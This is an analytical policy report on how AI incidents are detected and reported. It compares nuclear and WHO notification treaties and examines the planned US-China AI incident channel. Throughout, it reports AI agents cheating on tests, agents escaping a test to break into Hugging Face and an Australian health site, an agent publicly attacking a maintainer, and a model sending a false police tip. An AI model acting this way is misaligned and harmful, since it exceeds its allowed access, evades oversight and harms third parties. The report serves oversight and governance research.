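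Employees know about incidents that a company detected but did not publish, and they sometimes notice what software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Abraham and colleagues recommend anonymous channels that protect whistleblowers, and legal protection or regulatory credit for companies that volunteer near misses. Staff reports can help auditors find hidden incidents, but they are less useful for measuring how often incidents occur, because the number of reports depends on how safe employees feel about speaking up.

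### Incidents compared with standard tests

Another way to compare developers is to give all their models the same test. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
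| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The test avoids most of the problems of incident counts. Gray Swan knows the number of runs, applies one definition of cheating and does not rely on developers' disclosures. The difference between 0.8% and 50.9% is far too large to explain by one company's greater candour. The results of the two Google models also differ much more than those of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Someone choosing a model may therefore learn more from comparing individual models than from comparing developers.

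The percentages measure how often models cheat in scenarios designed to tempt them, not how often accidents happen. A model that cheats in 62.8% of these scenarios will not necessarily cheat in most of its ordinary work, and most cheating harms nobody outside the task. The results could also change with a different set of scenarios. A developer can train its next model to do well on a known test without making it more honest elsewhere.

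Tests of released models also cannot show how carefully a company handles the models it has not released. OpenAI had the best score in Gray Swan's results but was also responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, in which most of the agents ran on an unreleased prototype. The score measures how a newer model behaved in Gray Swan's scenarios, while the break-in also depended on OpenAI's network barriers, its response to alarms and its decision to resume testing. The scores don't reveal those failures, and a reader who knew only about the break-in might wrongly assume that OpenAI's current public model is unusually prone to cheating.

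Tests can find a problem before anyone is hurt, but their designers have to think of it first. Sidhu and colleagues note that real use produces failures that pre-release assessments did not anticipate. Incidents can therefore give designers ideas for new tests. For example, a tester could recreate Anthropic's faulty set-up for every developer's model and measure how often each one attacks a real-looking target. Developers may already have trained their models on the published case, so the tester would also need variations that the models have not seen.

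## Nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, where rival states already have a duty to notify

AI developers control most of what outsiders learn about failures inside their laboratories. Governments, by contrast, have accepted a legal duty to report their own nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, even to rivals, though their compliance has been uneven. The United States and the Soviet Union promised in 1971 to warn each other about accidents with nuclear weapons. Most governments took on a similar duty for nuclear power after the Chernobyl disaster, and nearly all must report dangerous disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO).

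### The 1971 agreement on nuclear weapons

American and Soviet leaders both feared that an accident could start a war. If a warhead exploded by mistake or an officer fired a missile without orders, the other side might think it was under attack and retaliate within minutes. The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) therefore requires each country to notify the other immediately in two situations:

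- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident could involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon;
- a missile warning system detects unidentified objects, or something appears to be interfering with the system.

In both situations, the duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. Each country must also announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond its territory toward the other.

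The agreement provides for no inspections. Each side pledges to take the measures it considers necessary against accidental or unauthorised use, according to the summary in Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. This is close to Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel". The agreement has no penalties either, but they are hardly necessary, because a government that kept quiet about an accidental launch would risk retaliation for an attack it had not ordered.

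The nearest AI equivalent would be an agent that broke into a rival's power grid or military network without orders. The agent's home government would have the same selfish reason to explain quickly, but the rival would have less reason to believe the explanation, since states often deny cyberattacks they ordered.

The *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) later gave each capital a permanently staffed office to reduce the risk of war through "misinterpretation, miscalculation, or accident". The centres have mostly exchanged routine notices, such as announcements of missile launches. These exchanges keep the equipment working and the staff in practice for an emergency.

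### Chernobyl and the 1986 Convention

The 1971 agreement covered weapons, so it did not apply when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, early on 26 April 1986. Moscow told no foreign government. Two days later, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. The Swedes established that the wind had carried the radiation from the Soviet Union. Soviet officials at first denied knowing of an accident, but that evening, almost three days after the explosion, Soviet television announced it in a few sentences. Other European countries could have used that time to keep cows off contaminated grass and warn parents about milk.

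Chatham House (2026) cites Chernobyl as evidence that lasting governance usually follows failure rather than foresight. The disaster led to binding conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. It also helped that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already existed and had published guidelines on exchanging information about such accidents. The agency's members adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) five months after the explosion, and it took effect a month later. It has 136 parties, four of them international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

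An accident triggers the duty to notify if it meets three conditions:

1. It involves a listed facility or activity. The list includes any nuclear reactor "wherever located", fuel plants, waste facilities, and the transport of fuel or waste.
2. It releases radioactive material, or is likely to.
3. The release has crossed a border or may do so, and could affect radiological safety in another state.

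The government must then notify the IAEA and every state that the release may affect. Notice is due "forthwith", but the Convention sets no deadline in hours. Because a likely release is enough, the duty can begin before anyone suffers harm, earlier than under most of California's SB 53. But the Convention does not cover an accident whose effects clearly stay inside one country. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, which released little radiation, probably would not have required notice.

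The duty to notify does not cover accidents involving nuclear weapons. Article 3 lets governments voluntarily report accidents outside that duty, and in 1986 all five recognised nuclear powers, including China, declared that they would do so for weapons. This was a political promise about their most secret technology, and they did not accept a legal duty to keep it.

The Convention requires the government to provide eight kinds of information. These translate fairly well to an AI incident, as a hypothetical notice about the Hugging Face break-in shows.

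| The Convention requires | A notice about the break-in could give |
|---|---|
| Time, exact location and nature of the accident | When the agents escaped, whose systems they entered and what they did there |
| Facility or activity involved | Which models were involved and what test they were taking |
| Assumed or established cause, and likely development | The suspected escape route, and whether any copies are still running |
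| Characteristics and quantity of the release | The number of agents and the credentials they hold |
| Weather and water conditions | Outside accounts and services through which the agents could spread |
| Results of environmental monitoring | Traces that other organisations can look for in their own logs |
| Protective measures taken or planned | Shutdowns and replacement of stolen credentials |
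| Predicted behaviour of the release | Systems the agents are likely to try next |

The government has to provide only what it knows at the time, but must send further information as the emergency develops. It may give details in confidence. It should also answer questions from affected states promptly, as far as reasonably practicable.

The Convention does not require the government to investigate the cause or publish its findings. In August 1986 Soviet experts gave the IAEA a long and unexpectedly frank account of Chernobyl that mostly blamed the plant's operators. The agency's safety advisers accepted much of it, but in 1992 they issued a revised report that gave far more weight to flaws in the reactor's design. OpenAI's and Anthropic's first explanations of their incidents also needed correction, which came within weeks.

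### The ruthenium cloud that no state acknowledged

In early October 2017, monitoring stations in almost every European country detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear reactors that is not normally present in the air. The French radiation safety institute IRSN (2018) considered the concentrations harmless but thought the release must have been quite large.

ASN, the French nuclear regulator, reasoned that a reactor accident would have released other artificial substances as well, so their absence suggested a plant that reprocesses spent fuel or makes radioactive sources. According to the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group's *Release of Ruthenium-106*, experts in several countries combined the measurements with weather data to simulate where the cloud had come from. The evidence pointed to Russia's southern Urals, where the Mayak plant reprocesses spent fuel.

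No country told the IAEA that it was the source, although ASN said the Convention required the source country to do so. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, attributed the ruthenium to natural background radiation. Weeks later, Russia's weather service said it had recorded extreme levels in the Urals, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Denies Nuclear Incident as Monitors Record Abnormal Radiation Levels* (2017). World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release* reports that, after a scientific study named Mayak as the likely source, Rosatom said its plants had had "no reportable events". Rosatom added that the Russian regulator and experts from an international inquiry had inspected Mayak in 2017 and found nothing to support the accusation.

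Rosatom's word "reportable" leaves open a legal defence. If the concentrations abroad were harmless, a government could argue that the release was not significant enough to require notice. California's officials reasoned similarly when they decided that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold. The defence is weak because the Convention covers releases that *could* be significant, and a government has to decide whether to notify before it knows how far a cloud will spread.

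The case also shows that detection and attribution are separate problems. The earlier rule for when a self-interested company stays silent becomes, for a state,

*n* × *t* × *S* < *D*

where *n* is the probability that outsiders notice the event, *t* is the probability that they can then trace it convincingly, and *S* and *D* are again the costs of exposure and disclosure. In 2017 outsiders certainly noticed, so *n* was 1. They traced the cloud well enough to persuade most experts, but not well enough to force an admission. *S* was low too, because the Convention has no inspectors or fines. A state can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but only if consultation fails, and any party may opt out of that procedure when it joins.

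Governments do use the notification system when they cannot hide an accident. Japan informed the IAEA of the emergency at Fukushima on the day of the earthquake in March 2011, when the disaster was already international news.

### How nuclear operators share their mistakes

The Convention covers emergencies that cross borders. The companies that run nuclear plants created a separate system for smaller events after two accidents that followed warnings.

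In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut off emergency cooling water, but realised their mistake in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn its other customers, but no effective warning had reached Three Mile Island by March 1979, when a valve stuck open there and the operators made the same error. Chernobyl also had a precursor, a 1975 accident near Leningrad in which fuel melted in a reactor of the same type. The Soviet authorities kept that accident secret.

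American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. Plants send it reports of unusual events, and its staff identify the important ones and tell every other plant what to change. INPO's inspection teams later check whether the plants have made the changes. In 1989, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) to exchange event reports and review one another's plants across borders. Both bodies keep most of what they learn confidential.

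The operators cooperated largely because the public does not distinguish carefully between nuclear companies. In 1987, a year after Chernobyl, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and the country closed its own plants. Operators therefore had good reason to worry about what others were hiding.

A shared interest was not enough by itself to bring the nuclear industry together. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for frontier AI, notes that from 1975 American law made nuclear operators help pay for a catastrophe at any other operator's plant. But they would pay only afterwards, and they created no effective body to regulate themselves until the Three Mile Island accident led them to found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The study describes the Frontier Model Forum as containing "the germ" of an INPO but still having a very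 long way to go. The obstacles it lists include distrust between competitors, antitrust law and different views of the risks. It recommends compulsory insurance, preferably through a company the developers own together, which would give each a financial interest in the others' precautions.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more optimistic. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power for groups such as the Forum, and conclude that voluntary schemes can be valuable. The nuclear case only partly supports this conclusion. Most American utilities in 1979 were regulated monopolies with their own territories, so they lost no customers by telling one another about a faulty valve. Frontier developers, however, compete for customers and staff. A scandal at one can harm the whole industry, but it can also benefit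 a rival that looks safer.

### Reporting outbreaks to the WHO

China was slow to tell other countries about SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease that began spreading in southern China in late 2002. In response, the WHO's members rewrote the International Health Regulations in 2005. Until then, the regulations had required governments to report only a few named diseases. According to Resolve to Save Lives (2026), the current version binds every WHO member that does not opt out.

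A government has 48 hours to assess an event, as WHO's *Reporting events* explains. It does so by answering four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Article 6, which the Council of the EU reproduces, also requires it to report any health measures it has taken. Even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by a wild virus or a new type of human influenza always requires notice.

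These deadlines are much shorter than California's 15 days for AI incidents, but they do not start until the health authorities know something is wrong. Officials can also delay the assessment or the notification. According to the UK government, its health ministry must approve a notification before it goes to the WHO.

As a partial check on governments, the WHO may act on reports from doctors, journalists or other countries and ask the government concerned to verify them. The government must give an initial reply within 24 hours. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The WHO asked the Chinese authorities about it the next day and received information on 3 January. This was after the deadline, but the information might have taken longer to arrive if the WHO had no power to ask for it.

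In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) adapt the list of diseases that always require notification. They propose escalating AI incidents to an international response immediately, before anyone confirms harm, in three cases: a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone steals a model's weights; or the developer loses control of a model. They argue that these cases leave little time to intervene and could cause severe, irreversible harm, and that nobody can see both the dangerous event and its consequences. For instance, a developer may know that its model has been stolen but not what the thief has done with it.

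Gomez and colleagues applied all eight of their criteria to ten real incidents and found that five warranted an international response, two an alert and three neither. One of the two that warranted an alert involved an AI coding agent that had publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its work. The sample is small, and the researchers acknowledge that others might classify the incidents differently.

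The health rules also apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate, while the US guidance of October 2026 excludes actions that an outside attacker directed. The health rules are the better model for notification between states, because a foreign hospital under attack needs a warning whether or not someone directed the attack.

### South Africa and the Omicron variant

South Africa reported a new variant of the coronavirus to the WHO on 24 November 2021. Its scientists had identified it unusually quickly, about two weeks after a patient gave the earliest confirmed sample. By 26 November, when the WHO named the variant Omicron, Britain, the European Union and the United States had all announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa.

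South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in detecting new variants. The bans began at the start of the main tourist season and came too late to keep the variant out, since Dutch laboratories later found it in samples from 19 and 23 November. The governments that imposed them knew little about Omicron and could reasonably hope to gain a few days. But the bans hurt the country that had given the warning, and another government could conclude that it should look less hard for new variants or wait for someone else to report first.

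The Regulations try to prevent this by requiring countries to restrict travel no more than they need to and to justify significant restrictions to the WHO, though the WHO has no power to lift them. In a report on preparing for serious AI incidents, The Future Society (2026) also lists the difficulty of giving anyone an incentive to disclose among the main problems.

A state that reported an AI incident could receive similar treatment. If Beijing told Washington that a Chinese model had escaped during a test, American politicians who already wanted to exclude Chinese AI would have a new argument for a ban. Some restrictions would be justified. Blocking the model's access to hospital networks, for example, could contain the danger, unlike a flight ban imposed after a virus has already spread. Governments could agree in advance to restrict only the model involved and to lift any restrictions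 once the developer has fixed it. Like the health rule, such an agreement would depend on governments' restraint.

### How far the conditions for disclosure hold for AI

These notification systems have worked best when the harm could cross borders, outsiders could detect it, a neutral body could receive the report, and the facts had little commercial value.

AI incidents cross borders easily. OpenAI's agents left thousands of posts on a German wiki, and one agent breached an Australian government health website. Gomez and colleagues therefore make cross-border spread one of their criteria. But many of the incidents a rival could learn most from happen during tests and harm nobody abroad. A duty modelled on the 1986 Convention would not cover these, and it probably would not have covered Three Mile Island either.

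Detection is a greater difficulty. Governments can measure radiation in the air without anyone's permission, and doctors notice when patients fall ill. Gomez and colleagues find that for most types of AI incident, the developers are almost the only ones who can see a danger early, and they have the least incentive to report it. The researchers call this "detection asymmetry" and treat it as an argument for compulsory reporting. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* also identifies detection and early warning as a weakness.

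Outsiders do sometimes detect AI incidents. Hugging Face detected its intruder, and Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that intelligence agencies and journalists discovered some state-run influence campaigns that had left no signal in any developer's systems. But tracing an AI incident to its source is harder than tracing the ruthenium was. Wind patterns can show roughly where a cloud started, whereas an agent can attack through rented servers in several countries. A government would therefore find it easier to hide an AI incident than a ruthenium release.

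AI has no equivalent of the IAEA or the WHO. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) cites both the 1986 Convention and the International Health Regulations, and proposes a system centred on the United Nations. Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from companies including Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. Karson and Koh also draw on nuclear and public health experience but prefer a channel between only the United States and China, because a small group is easier to coordinate and has fewer competing agendas.

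A two-country channel would probably be quicker to set up, especially since the United States has left the WHO and distrusts new global bodies. But it would not warn a third country whose systems were under attack. When the IAEA is notified of a nuclear accident, it must inform other states that may be affected, and an AI channel would need a similar rule.

AI incident reports differ from those in the older cases most in their commercial value. A rival gains almost nothing from knowing the height of a radioactive cloud or the symptoms of a new disease, but an account of how AI agents coordinated an attack could be useful to a competitor or an army. Governments could exclude nuclear weapons from the Convention's binding duty and still include power stations because the two are largely separate. Civilian and military AI are harder to separate, since the same model may write software for a bank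 and find weaknesses in a foreign network. If an AI agreement copied the exemption for weapons, a government could claim it for almost any incident that involved an advanced model.

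## The incident channel between the United States and China

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up their first communication channel dedicated to AI incidents. But by early December, neither government had publicly defined an incident, named the officials who would answer an alert, or explained what would happen after one.

### From Beijing to Washington

The American proposal changed between two summits. At the Beijing summit in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Because it targeted criminals and terrorists, the protocol would not have required either government to admit that one of its companies had lost control of a model. Bessent expected talks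 on it to start within four to eight weeks.

On 20 September Bessent described a different proposal, a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He had spent the weekend in New York with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, preparing for Xi Jinping's visit. According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press report, Bessent wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparent". Break-ins by American models had become public between the two proposals, which probably helps explain the change, though this is an inference from the dates.

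Chinese state media revealed less about the weekend's talks. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report published by China Daily, described the AI talks as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. The Associated Press found no specifics in Xinhua's account.

Bessent and He are economic officials, and they were also negotiating tariffs that same weekend. Sheehan and Thorbecke had both wanted AI safety kept out of that kind of bargaining. It helped that Bessent and He already met regularly and could reach their presidents quickly. But an AI channel that grew out of trade talks may suffer when those talks go badly.

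Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. The next day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House published one late that night.

### Two official texts

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) each cover the dialogue and the channel in a few sentences. The American wording below is as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

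| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

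According to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout and does not mention any agreement on the name. This may be only a difference in vocabulary, since the Trump administration uses its term for AI in general. But an American official could later argue that "SI incidents" means only those involving the most advanced models. That reading could exclude the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent it, is a small model that few people would call superintelligent.

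China's list contains a separate promise that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The AI channel therefore appears to be civilian, at least for now. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the new working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

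The American side immediately set limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. A voluntary channel between two governments is compatible with that position, but a common regulator or compulsory inspections would not be.

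Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other.

### What November added

Bessent gave a little more detail on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The Treasury released the text, and Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) quotes it at length. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing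 advanced models before release, much as Sheehan had recommended in July.

Each government could use the channel to promptly warn the other when its models were involved in a serious incident, according to the summary in EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Unlike the September proposal, the channel would cover more than threats to national security, and each government would warn the other about its own country's models. The second difference makes the channel a form of mutual disclosure, whereas the May protocol would mainly have dealt with a common enemy.

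Xinhua's report on the evening, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), mentions the dialogue but not the channel. This omission is only weak evidence of reluctance on China's part, because its foreign ministry had already published China's agreement to the channel.

A week after the speech, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

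Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. This may have been the promised exchange, depending on how one reads the September texts. The Korea Times took the November date to mean the presidents' meeting, and if so, they kept the promise. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session for officials or experts, who would have to settle the details.

The main AI result that Bessent reported from Shenzhen was that both presidents agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This Reuters report does not mention the incident channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on guardrails, but the other accounts of the meeting do not confirm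 it.

The presidents also disagreed in Shenzhen about the wider rules, with Xi calling for the two countries to coordinate on safety and Trump opposing global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will have another chance to settle how the channel will work.

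### A design for the channel

The most detailed public design predates the agreement. Karson Elmgren, who manages international strategy research at IAPS, and Clarissa Koh published it after the Beijing summit as a preview of a longer report. IAPS does not appear to have released the full report, and Elmgren and Koh call their recommendations provisional.

The presidents of the United States and China already have a hotline, and their defence ministries have another, the Defense Telephone Link. Neither has staff who could explain what an AI system is doing or judge how serious it is. The defence link also requires 48 hours' notice to arrange a call. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's servers from 11 to 13 July, so a call requested on the first day would have taken place at about the time the attack ended.

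Karson and Koh want the new channel to have these features:

- **Two members.** The United States and China lead in frontier AI.
- **Voluntary communication.** Neither side takes on an enforceable commitment or gains an advantage over the other.
- **Technical facts only.** Officials would not use the channel to argue about who was to blame, exchange intelligence or debate AI governance.
- **Shared risks.** It would cover malfunctions, loss of control, theft, misuse by non-state actors and unintended effects across borders. Clearly hostile acts by a state would go through other channels.
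- **Routine use.** Regular exchanges outside emergencies would keep it working.
- **Civilian hosts.** Military contacts are especially likely to stop when relations deteriorate.
- **Formal recognition.** Both governments would provide for its renewal and continue to pay for it.
- **Room to grow.** The two countries could later widen its scope or admit others.

The State Department could lead on the American side, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with frontier developers. The department already runs the American nuclear risk reduction centre, which has a diplomat as director and a senior military officer as deputy. An AI version could have a diplomat as director and a deputy from CAISI.

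On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry would be the natural counterpart but lacks technical expertise. Karson and Koh therefore suggest pairing it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's leading AI regulator, or having the regulator take the lead. The regulator is both a state body and a Communist Party organ, and they recommend that it take part in its state capacity.

None of these four bodies was prominent in public accounts of the negotiations, which Bessent and He conducted. Their economic teams could hand the work over once the two sides have agreed on the details. If the Treasury keeps the work, the officials who receive an alert about a runaway agent may know more about trade policy than about AI.

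The ban on disputes over blame is sensible but hard to apply. A government under attack most wants to know whether anyone ordered the attack, and the most useful reply, "that agent is ours, and nobody told it to do this", would itself be a statement about responsibility. The channel could handle this through narrow technical questions, such as whether a server address belongs to an American developer. Hugging Face and OpenAI matched their records in a similar way on 20 July.

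### How different thresholds would work

The American descriptions of an incident differ from each other and from the IAPS definition. The table applies each to three real events and one hypothetical event. The answers are judgements, and officials could reasonably reach different ones.

| Event | September proposal: could affect national security | November speech: serious incident involving a country's own models | Karson and Koh: danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response |
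|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals steal a frontier model's weights (hypothetical) | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Arguable | Probably | Probably not |
| An OpenAI model enters a restricted part of Australia's Medicare statistics service | Unlikely | Arguable | No |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 exploits a loophole in a test | No | Arguable | No |

The IAPS definition would keep alerts few enough for each to get attention. But it would exclude most of the incidents that became public in 2026, including those from which the other country's developers could learn most. The routine exchanges could cover these less urgent cases. Separate lists for immediate alerts and regular discussion would work better than a single threshold for both.

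### Calls that nobody answered

Previous US-China hotlines have failed during crises, when they were most needed. Karson and Koh report that American calls to Beijing went unanswered in 1999 and 2001.

In May 1999, during the war over Kosovo, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had attacked the wrong building because of faulty maps, but many in China believed the attack was deliberate. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days.

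According to Karson and Koh, China left the defence link unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and after a Chinese balloon flew over the United States in 2023. China never formally suspended the link, but in 2022 it cancelled several related military talks in retaliation for Pelosi's visit, which made the link practically useless.

The embassy bombing is the closest parallel to an AI accident, because Washington was trying to explain that it had been a mistake. If an American AI agent shut down a Chinese hospital network, American officials would again be calling with an explanation that Chinese officials might not believe. Officials in Beijing might also find it politically difficult to answer the call before the leadership had decided how to respond.

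IAPS's remedies would help with part of this. An engineer who talks to a foreign counterpart every month can probably call them without making a political statement. Kelly and colleagues similarly want a "habit of talking" before the first crisis. But civilian hosts offer less protection than Karson and Koh hope. After Pelosi's visit, China also suspended talks on climate change, drugs and other civilian subjects.

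With written notices, the channel would depend less on someone answering the phone. An American official could send the facts in an agreed form, and Chinese technical staff could read them and protect their networks even if their superiors refused to reply. The nuclear risk reduction centres exchange routine notices in a similar way. A government could still ignore a message to show displeasure, but doing so would put its own hospitals at risk.

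### Would China demand something in return?

Karson and Koh consider one objection particularly important for American officials: China might ask for concessions before agreeing to take part, as it has with earlier arrangements. It could ask for looser chip controls, for example. The United States would then be making concessions in return for information that both countries ought to want anyway.

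They answer that neither side can use the channel as leverage if both believe they need it about equally. They see signs that the two governments' views of the risk are converging. In the United States, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability. That decision seems to have changed the administration's approach, and an executive order on oversight of frontier models followed. In China, Xi has called for systems to monitor technology and respond to emergencies, and has named "technological loss of control" as a concern. Chinese experts also worried about Mythos.

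The September agreement partly supports this answer, since neither official text mentions an American concession on AI in exchange for the channel. But the texts also covered tariffs, coal and Iran, so an outsider cannot tell what each side gave in exchange for what. In May, however, Bessent had suggested that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. If Beijing sees the talks that way, its interest could fade as Chinese models catch up.

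Agreeing to set up a channel is also easier than keeping it open. In 1999 both governments had a strong interest in avoiding a war, yet the phone still went unanswered. China did not publicly withdraw from the AI talks after the new chip restrictions of November, which is mildly encouraging, but the channel had not yet started work, so China could not have suspended it.

Washington could also send most of the alerts, because American developers have disclosed far more incidents than Chinese developers have. Members of Congress might call this a gift to a rival, and Chinese officials might take the imbalance as a sign of American recklessness. A record of routine exchanges would at least show whether China was also supplying useful information.

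### Would Washington know in time?

The US government has no general legal right to be told about AI incidents. The state reporting laws are narrow, the October federal guidance is voluntary, and the White House was still building its reporting system in November.

If the channel had existed in July and Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the warning would have come too late to stop the attack, even if OpenAI had told Washington at once and Washington had told Beijing within the hour. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began and a week after it ended.

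The total delay has three parts:

*total delay* = *time for the developer to find out* + *time to tell its government* + *time to tell the other government*

The channel shortens only the third part. In the Philadelphia case, the first part alone took Anthropic 72 days, so reducing the third from two days to one hour would have made almost no difference. That reduction would matter much more if a developer saw its agents escape and could not stop them, because then the first part might take only minutes.

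Karson and Koh would start work on the channel without waiting for better domestic reporting. But officials should not expect many early warnings until developers monitor their agents better.

### What Chinese law requires

China requires much faster reporting of attacks on computer networks than the United States does. Since 1 November 2025, the Cyberspace Administration has required network operators to report any cybersecurity incident at or above the second-lowest of four severity levels. An incident reaches that level if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of over 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

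| Who operates the network | Deadline for the first report | Deadline for officials to pass on a major incident |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Central government bodies | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Other operators | 4 hours | 1 hour |

A serious intrusion at a Chinese power company could reach the national regulator within 90 minutes of its discovery, whereas California gives an AI developer 15 days to report most critical safety incidents. Chinese operators must also submit a fuller account of the incident, including its causes and lessons, within 30 days of dealing with it. The rules offer a limited safe harbour, since officials may reduce or waive penalties for an operator that took reasonable precautions, reported on time and responded properly.

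However, these rules are designed for victims. They cover harm to a network and its data, whatever the cause, so an attack by an AI agent would count. But if a Chinese developer's agent escaped and broke into an American company, the harmed network would be in the United States, and the rules do not clearly require the developer to report. They also would not normally cover a loophole found during a test. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to report some problems with their own services, but that duty concerns illegal content.

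China's leadership issued a National Emergency Response Plan in 2025 that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics as events officials should prepare for. The plan covers the government's response but does not require developers to report incidents, so it does not give Beijing a reliable way to learn about an accident inside a laboratory.

The United States and China would therefore often have different information about the same incident. If an American agent entered a Chinese power company's systems, Chinese officials could know about the intrusion within hours but not whose agent it was. The American developer might have records that would identify the agent but not know that anything was wrong. The channel should therefore let the victim's government ask questions. If each side only reported on its own models, Chinese officials would receive no warning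 in this case, because nobody in the United States would know there was an incident to report.

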